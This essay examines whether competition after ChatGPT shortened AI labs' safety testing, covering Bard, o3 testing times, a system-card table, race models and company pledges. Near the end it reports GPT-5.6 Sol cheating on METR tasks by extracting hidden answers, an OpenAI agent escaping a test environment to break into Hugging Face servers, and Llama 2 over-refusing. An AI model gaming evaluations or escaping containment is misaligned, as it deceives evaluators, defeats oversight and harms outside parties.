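When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it relied less on choosing its users and more on preparing the model. It also offered the weights for commercial use, to any company with fewer than 700 million users. Before the release, it had trained the model on more than a million human annotations and hired people to try to make it misbehave. Several leaders of this training came from the Galactica team. Taylor told Lambert that hallucinations had left them "quite scarred", and that they pressed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, partly so that models would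 "know what they don't know". Scialom said one of the two main complaints about Llama 2 was that it was too safe. For instance, it would refuse to "kill" a computer program.

Meta also held back the 34-billion-parameter model, which had scored worse than the other sizes on a safety measure. The team did not know whether the model or the test was at fault. Scialom said finding out would have taken up to three weeks, so Meta released the other three sizes without waiting.

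## Did competition shorten testing and staged release after ChatGPT?

Good evidence that competition shortened testing or staged release would be a shorter test than the one before, a manager overruling a reviewer's objection, or a skipped release stage, with someone inside the company giving a rival as the reason. Competition and chatbot mistakes alone are not enough. All of these kinds of evidence appear in the record after ChatGPT, but seldom together. The case is strongest for Google in early 2023, when reporters from two news organisations saw internal documents and talked to staff. It is weaker for OpenAI, because the reported cut in testing time comes from unnamed people and the published figures only partly agree with them. Nearly all the evidence concerns general chatbots, so there is very little about scientific models.

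### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The fullest account of the decision is a Reuters report from June 2026, which Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had been working on a chat-based assistant, and that its managers had once considered launching it in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model. In mid-November 2022, the managers heard that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was building a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to get one ready as fast as they could. One of the four remembered the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

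The Reuters account relies on four people, a decent number, and explicitly identifies the rival. But they were speaking more than three years after the events, during a public feud between two companies that were both about to sell shares, and Reuters cites no documents from the time. None of the four describes a safety test that OpenAI dropped. The account establishes that the schedule was much shorter, which presumably left less time for testing along with everything else. OpenAI doesn't seem to have hurried GPT-4 itself, which outside experts had been probing for months and which still came out in March.

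OpenAI's board also had no say in the launch of ChatGPT, which removed a possible check on it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued it over its change from a non-profit into a business, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that the court heard Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. Former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had little confidence in the information it was getting. It is hard to say whether the directors would have stopped what then looked like a minor research demo.

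Anthropic had a chatbot, an early version of Claude, but had decided not to release it. It released Claude in March 2023. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Perrigo for *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 *TIME* profile, that he had held back the early version because he wanted more internal safety testing and wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected that the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he gave the same explanation on a podcast in February 2026.

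Perrigo spoke to Amodei and nine senior employees, so this is the company's own account of a decision that makes it look good. The dates are at least consistent with it (Reuters dates the first version to early 2022, Perrigo to the summer). If both stories are right, Anthropic held Claude back partly to avoid a race, but a rumour that Claude existed still led to one.

### Google and Meta look for faster reviews

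Google also had chatbots but hadn't opened them to the general public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how the company's agenda changed in nine days. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. A group of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council was supposed to consider the safety of such products, and Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade them to give up their usual caution. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Walker told four employees to throw out a presentation they'd spent weeks on and make a new one over the weekend.

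In January 2023 *The New York Times* described Google's new approach, based on a company presentation it had seen. A "green lane" would speed up approval by the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics. Product teams would do some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Altman commented on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

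Google considered lowering the pass mark for at least one pre-launch test as well as shortening its reviews, so the changes would have removed more than waiting time. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, describes a December 2022 meeting where Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores a product needed before launch. Engineers would still have to reach 100 per cent for child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said they might not need 99 per cent, and that 80 or 85 "or something" might be enough. The reason was the pace of releases.

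The evidence about Meta is thinner. A *Washington Post* report, which ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, drew on six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Only one of them described the memos in which Meta staff urged the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Meta's Joelle Pineau replied that the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient but prioritized making the right decisions.

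Staff requests for quicker approval don't show that managers granted it. A month later, Meta made researchers fill in a form before they could download Llama, a stricter release than Galactica's. But ChatGPT's success did bother people at Meta. Yann LeCun complained that the company's chatbot Blenderbot, released three months before ChatGPT, was boring "because it was made safe".

### Bard's launch and the telescope

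Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The promotional material showed a user asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such picture in 2004. Astronomers pointed out the error, and when it reached the news on 8 February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.

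The mistake probably came from NASA's announcement in September 2022 that Webb had taken *its* first direct image of a planet around another star. Dropping "its" makes the claim false but leaves it sounding just as confident. An astronomer would catch the error at once, but most other readers would have no reason to doubt the claim, and evidently nobody at Google who approved the advertisement noticed the error.

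The error alone shows that Google didn't fact-check an advertisement, which is different from failing to test a model. Google's response is better evidence about its testing. It said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with trusted outside testers. Google had therefore announced the product before that stage of testing began.

Google's employees had been finding much worse errors in Bard. Bloomberg saw screenshots of internal discussions in which one worker called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone hurt or killed. A February message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless" had nearly 7,000 views, and many readers agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts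 badly wrong.

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that advised against launching Bard yet because it might do harm. People with knowledge of the events told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards as an "experiment". *The New York Times* reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard's statements were inaccurate and dangerous. Its article drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, according to *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a post by the blogger apicciano that reproduced much of it. Some of the 15 may also be among Bloomberg's 18 sources, so the two counts can't simply be added together.

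Gennai disputed part of this. She said that she had added to her team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Her account still suggests that the reviewers were overruled, but by that group rather than by her. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought that Bard had been checked well enough and was safer than its competitors. They may have been right that it was safer, since an 80 per cent fairness score might still have been higher than a rival's.

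Of the episodes after ChatGPT, this one comes closest to showing that competition rushed a release. Reviewers objected, managers went ahead, and the workers gave OpenAI's success as the reason. It is also the only episode in which the main objection was that the model produced false statements.

### Microsoft's objections came first

Microsoft had released a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine about six weeks before Bard opened. Microsoft ethicists and other employees had objected in several documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode "the factual foundation of modern society". The *Times* dates these objections to ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard, or around May 2022. Microsoft was already planning its chatbot then, half a year before ChatGPT existed, so the idea can't have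 come from competition after ChatGPT. That competition may well have affected the release date and how seriously managers took the objections.

The most quoted document in the affair is an internal email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent in March 2023. He wrote that worrying now about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term and the difference can be a matter of weeks. Schillace clearly expressed the attitude that critics suspected, but Bing's chatbot was already out, so the email is evidence of how at least one executive was thinking and can't explain that launch.

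Both companies kept some form of staged release. They told the *Times* that they had limited the scope of their first releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. But the time between stages shortened. OpenAI had spread four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, whereas Google opened Bard about six weeks after announcing it.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its models for dangerous abilities. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, but some testers of o3, a new model that worked through problems step by step before answering, had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current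 tester who thought OpenAI should become more cautious as its models improved.

The sources also said the tests had become shallower. Testers can find out what a determined criminal could do with a model by fine-tuning it on, say, virology papers and measuring how much it improves. This takes special data, money and outside experts. OpenAI had promised such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also objected that testers often got a *checkpoint*, an intermediate version of the model, rather than the one the public would use.

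People close to the work said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also correctly pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

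Comparing six months with days exaggerates the change somewhat, because the six months were the whole period in which people probed GPT-4, while the days were how long particular testers had with o3. OpenAI never published how long any one tester had access to GPT-4, and other o3 testers had longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had worked on o3 and a smaller related model for three weeks, although OpenAI's system card gives the figure as 15 days. Three weeks is still far less than six months, and the eight sources may have been right about the cases they knew.

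### What the system cards show

Developers now often state in a system card how long outsiders had access to a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect these statements and spot-checked the results. The table lists the main statements.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruited from August 2022, access time not stated |
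| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About two and a half months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
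| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times were clearly longer in 2023 and early 2024, at least for the expert groups that OpenAI recruited itself. Testing times did not decline steadily after that. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, while the *Financial Times* was reporting cuts, and then fell to two weeks. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout and shortest in 2026. Anthropic had once held back a chatbot to test it for longer, but it did no better than OpenAI on this measure.

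The list leaves out every model whose developer published no testing time, and a tester who gets a model a week before launch may not spend the whole week testing it. System cards also don't include reasons for these times, so the claim that competition shortened them relies on the *Financial Times*'s sources.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Few of the testing periods since late 2024 come near that. GPT-5's is the closest, since METR first got a version four weeks before release. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try basic tricks for getting around the safeguards, and will find the obvious problems. But they usually can't design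 a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat a run that failed, so they may miss a dangerous ability (a false negative).

Claude Opus 4.6 is a mild example of shortened testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got a first version 12 days before the launch and had less time than that to work on it. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than rushing one, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's assessment.

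A company could test a model for a month and still leave no time to act on the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, asks developers to state how much time their safety teams had to consider the results before release. It cites press reports that teams had hours or days in some past releases.

### Testimony and the pace of releases in 2026

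Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony from named witnesses, which the earlier reporting lacked. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch reports that this was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Campbell did not think the model was very risky, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

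Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to avoid the same kind of review. She said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman later testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

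The testimony is good evidence of a skipped stage in the India case and of an intention to skip one in the other case. It is weaker evidence about competition. Campbell said in general terms that OpenAI had shifted from research to products, but in the reported testimony neither she nor Murati named a rival's release as the reason for bypassing the board. The suit was also brought by a competitor, though Campbell agreed under cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of the competitor's own company, xAI.

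Releases have become so frequent that a month of testing is hard to fit between them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models in their studies commit to a method, then wait for the next model before running it. To show that the wait would be bearable, the paper calculates how long it would have lasted from a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. The average was 14.5 days and the median was 10.3. A company that started a test of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, on a random day could therefore expect a new model, possibly its own, to be released around halfway through.

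Frequent releases also strain outside testers' capacity. If a company released four models in seven weeks (35 working days) and wanted 20 days of outside testing for each, the tests would have to overlap heavily. Enough testers could manage this, so a fast pace doesn't prove that a company tests less. But the same small group of outside organisations would have to examine several of the company's models at once, along with other companies' models.

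eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute didn't test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute's findings on earlier models had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Competition may have had little to do with this. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, so Anthropic may have withheld it because the model was sensitive rather than because the company was short of time.

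### Explanations other than competition

OpenAI's explanation, automation, is at least partly true. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, which took people weeks in 2022. Companies also now start testing earlier. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes internal tests that run throughout development, so that developers can correct weaknesses during training. If most of the testing happens before outsiders get the model, a short final check matters less.

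But automated tests are best at repeating questions somebody has already thought of. In November 2026 Anthropic itself warned that tests using single prompts can miss problems that develop over a conversation. Automation also doesn't much help an outside group that gets the model for three days and has to build a new test, as Apollo would have had to.

Tests may also have become shorter because the steps between models are smaller. A minor update doesn't need six months of testing, and Charnock and colleagues accept that lighter access may be enough for one. This could justify a short test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example. It is a weaker defence of the short tests of o1-preview and o3, which introduced a new way of working. Small steps also add up, as they did with GPT-2, so a company that takes one every few weeks can make a large advance without any single release seeming to need a long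 test.

More time would not have solved every problem either. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with much better access than testers used to get, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version. METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that its result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable. Two more weeks would have given METR more data, but it would still have had to decide how to interpret the cheating. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators generally doubted that test results predict how a model behaves in the real world.

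That doubt is part of a legitimate case for releasing early. Some researchers share OpenAI's view that once a company has dealt with the predictable risks, it can discover the others only by letting people use the product. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had gained a real advantage from two years of user feedback, such as a "thumbs down" on a bad answer. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, said engagement rose by more than 30 per cent the first time his company used such feedback. The Galactica team had wanted real users for much the same reason.

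This method can easily miss factual errors, though. Users can give a thumbs down to a rude, useless or absurd answer, but a user who asked about the Webb telescope because they didn't know the answer would probably give the false claim a thumbs up. Engagement measures whether people like talking to a chatbot, and some answers they like will be wrong.

The caution that competition wore down may also have been weaker than it seems. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, thought Google had been slow mainly because it had no business reason to risk its reputation, and that the people warning about harm had never had much power. Google employees told the *Post* that fear of bad publicity had kept good technology from becoming products. A chatbot that gives one answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. On this account,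 ChatGPT changed which choice was better for business rather than defeating a safety culture, and safety reviews that had agreed with Google's business interests now conflicted with them. This explanation fits the evidence from Google rather well, and under it competition still caused the change.

### Chatbots and scientific models

Competition had begun to affect releases before ChatGPT. In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* pointed out that OpenAI had built restrictions into its image generator DALL·E 2, but a smaller rival attracted the attention with Stable Diffusion, which had far fewer. Galactica is the only scientific model for which someone in charge has named a rival as a reason to hurry. Because it came out before ChatGPT, it can support the claim that competition leads to premature releases, but not the claim that ChatGPT started this.

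The most visible scientific release since then has been GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences that OpenAI announced in April 2026. OpenAI limited access to it because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Other companies were restricting their most powerful models to approved users at about the same time. Competition was at least as intense as in 2023, so it evidently doesn't always end staged release. It seems to have shortened the stages for products open to anyone, while fear of misuse has brought stages back for a few models with dangerous capabilities.

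The testing times also cover tests for dangerous capabilities, not accuracy. METR, SecureBio and the British institute tested whether a model could escape human control or help somebody make a weapon or break into computers. They did not check whether it invents references or gives the wrong melting point. A company could shorten the danger tests while improving its checks on accuracy, so the testing times don't show how well it catches confident scientific errors. No developer seems to have published a comparable record of how long it spends checking accuracy, for a scientific model or a general one.

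Bard is therefore the most relevant case, although Google never marketed it as a scientific model. Its testers complained about accuracy, its best-known mistake was about astronomy, and Google released it while its staff were still reporting wrong answers to simple factual questions.

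## Why does a rival's release change a cautious developer's decision, and can rules remove the pressure?

Google's managers opened Bard to the public although some of their own reviewers had advised against it. Carelessness may explain the decision, but managers who would prefer six months of testing can also release after one month, because what they lose by waiting depends on what a rival does in the meantime.

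### Two labs and two tests

In an invented example, two labs have built scientific models that are about equally good. Each lab must choose between testing for one month and testing for six, without knowing the other's choice. Their sales will total 100. If they release together, each gets 50. If one releases five months ahead, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Users will find errors in both models, which will cost a lab 10 in refunds, repairs and lost goodwill if it tested for one month, and 2 if it tested for six.

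| | Lab B tests for six months | Lab B tests for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests for six months | A earns 48, B earns 48 | A earns 28, B earns 60 |
| Lab A tests for one month | A earns 60, B earns 28 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B tests for six months, A earns 48 by also testing for six months and 60 by testing for one. If B tests for one month, A earns 28 by testing for six and 40 by testing for one. A therefore earns 12 more with the short test whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both labs test for one month and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 48 if both had tested for six. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even when neither lab is reckless or misinformed. Here, both labs know that the short test lets more errors through and have accounted for those errors correctly.

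The advantage of 12 is 20 in extra sales minus 8 in extra errors, so it disappears once errors after a short test cost a lab more than 22. If they cost 25, a lab that releases before its rival earns 45 instead of 48, and a lab that matches a hasty rival earns 25 instead of 28. Both labs then test for six months without an agreement.

Only losses that the lab itself bears count towards the 22. If a wrong figure for a toxic dose does 100 worth of damage in hospitals and the developer loses only 10 in cancelled subscriptions, the developer considers only the 10 when deciding whether to release. Economists call the other 90 a *negative externality*. The value of Google's parent company fell sharply after Bard's telescope error, but this is weak evidence that mistakes already cost developers enough to make them careful. The error appeared in an advertisement, and investors may have been worrying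 more about Google's position against OpenAI than about the error itself.

### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher race, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and a failure is a disaster for all of them. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.

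The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. Enmity runs from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has just made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss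 balance when

$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or increasing enmity reduces safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

The surprising result concerns information. Putting *μ* = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

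| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows only that it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. It would do so because a 70 per cent chance of success is better than a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore lowers its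 safety to 0.3, where the other team can no longer undercut it, and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the enmity and on *μ*. With an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer in the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing only one's own capability can be safer when capability matters more.

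OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was building a chatbot looks like a small case of the same effect. Every lab can now see from public rankings of AI systems how close its rivals are, and by this model that should make labs less careful. But the result applies only to information about capability, so it gives labs no reason to hide their safety tests from rivals.

The model also fits confident scientific errors poorly in other ways. Its race ends when one firm wins, whereas labs release new language models every few weeks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that setting every payoff to 0 after a disaster assumes the disaster hits all firms equally. An invented reference hurts the person who relied on it and perhaps the company that produced it, while the company's rivals may even benefit. The model in *To regulate or not* (2019)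 is closer to this situation, because safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, and the risk of an accident falls only on the developer that ignored safety. It also distinguishes races that need few rounds of development from those that need many.

The threat of a shared disaster can restrain the two labs only if each expects the other to wait. Suppose both labs suffer a loss *D* if either of them tests for only one month. If B is certain to test briefly, A suffers the loss whatever it does, so the short test is still better for A by 12, however large *D* is. If B is certain to wait, only A's own haste would cause the loss, so A waits if *D* is more than 12. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses roughly this logic to argue against the common intuition that a big enough catastrophe will eventually frighten the racers into stopping. Its players race as if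 the risk were not there, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting.

### When cooperation becomes rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would get companies out of such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They take a lab that expects its rival to cooperate, meaning to develop its system responsibly, with probability *p*. The lab should cooperate too if

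$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b>p\,c+(1-p)\,d$$

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone cuts corners, and *d* when both do. In the two-lab example these are 48, 28, 60 and 40.

Their five conditions for cooperation follow from the inequality. Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (*p* rises), gain more from waiting together (*a* rises), are hurt less by waiting alone (*b* rises), gain less from jumping ahead (*c* falls) or do worse when both race (*d* falls).

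Putting in the example's numbers gives 28 + 20*p* on the left and 40 + 20*p* on the right. The left side is smaller by 12 whatever *p* is, so even a lab that was certain its rival would wait would release early. Trust starts to matter once the payoffs change. With the shared loss *D*, the lab should wait if *p* × *D* is more than 12. If *D* is 30, that means it must think the chance of its rival waiting is above 40 per cent. Meetings and joint statements between labs are therefore useful mainly when something else has already reduced the gain from releasing early.

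Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought it was most likely because regulation, liability and the market make these companies pay for more of the harm. The figure that is 10 in the example would already be above 22 for a drug company.

### Where the example breaks down

The dilemma depends on how much the first lab gains. If it takes less than 58 of the 100 in sales, the short test is no longer more profitable, even if errors cost the same as before. Askell and colleagues stress that being first is often no advantage, because a later company can learn from the leader's research, from how the market responds and from clearer regulation. Galactica appeared two weeks before ChatGPT and gained nothing from being first. A lab may therefore rush because it wrongly believes that being first is an advantage,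 and in that case better information would help more than a new rule.

Reputation can reward waiting directly. Suppose some buyers, such as hospitals and drug companies, prefer a model that has been tested for six months, so a lab that waits while its rival releases early gets 45 in sales and the rival gets 55. Then waiting is better whether the rival waits (48 against 45) or releases early (43 against 40). But this works only if buyers know which model is more reliable. Askell and colleagues expected buyers of complex AI systems to know little about their safety, and a developer that overestimates its own system may skip precautions it would otherwise have taken. Reputation should work best on errors that people notice quickly. A developer may lose a customer who looks up a reference and finds it false, but probably not one who is given a slightly wrong melting point.

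The example also has only one round. In a series of releases, a lab that jumps ahead gains 12 once. If its rival responds by testing briefly from then on, both earn 40 per round instead of 48, and two more releases more than cancel the gain. Askell and colleagues think for this reason that one-round models make the problem look too hopeless. They add that companies often can't tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, which is a serious difficulty here because many developers don't publish their testing times.

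Finally, the table treats B's choice as fixed while A decides, although A's haste may cause B to hurry too. Google declared its "code red" because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this point against the view that companies and countries must race to build AI with human-level general abilities. It accepts that the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, but argues that they overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It concludes that racing isn't even in the racer's own interest. This argument seems right for a leader whose rivals are still undecided, but it is less help to a lab whose rival has already released a model.

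### Company pledges

In the example, a lab that promises to test for six months whatever happens earns 28 if the other lab takes advantage of that promise. Anthropic made a similar promise about catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

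Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

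Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could not argue that they were safe, though the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. It had also set itself some security requirements that perhaps no company could meet without government help.

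Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when all the relevant competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case Anthropic will hold back until it at least matches them. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that creates the pressure. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix with these commitments.

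OpenAI had written an exception for rivals' releases into its own policy ten months before Anthropic's change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

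The example gives conditional promises more support than the critics did. If A promises to wait whatever B does, B's best reply is to release early and earn 60. If A convincingly promises to wait only as long as B does, B earns 48 by waiting and 40 by releasing, so it waits. This requires A to learn of B's release at once and have a model ready, and B to believe that A will wait if B does. But a third lab with no scruples can release early and free all the others from their promises. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response, but a standard just above the worst in the industry may still be low.

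Anthropic's policy change has probably weakened trust in company promises of any kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. That last judgment is too strong, because Anthropic built its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse partly to comply with its own policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. However, Anthropic could maintain these safeguards even if its rivals did not do the same.

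None of these promises covers wrong answers, so OpenAI or Anthropic could release a model that invented half its references without breaking them. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy concerns risks on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems.

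### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

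In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and source code. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

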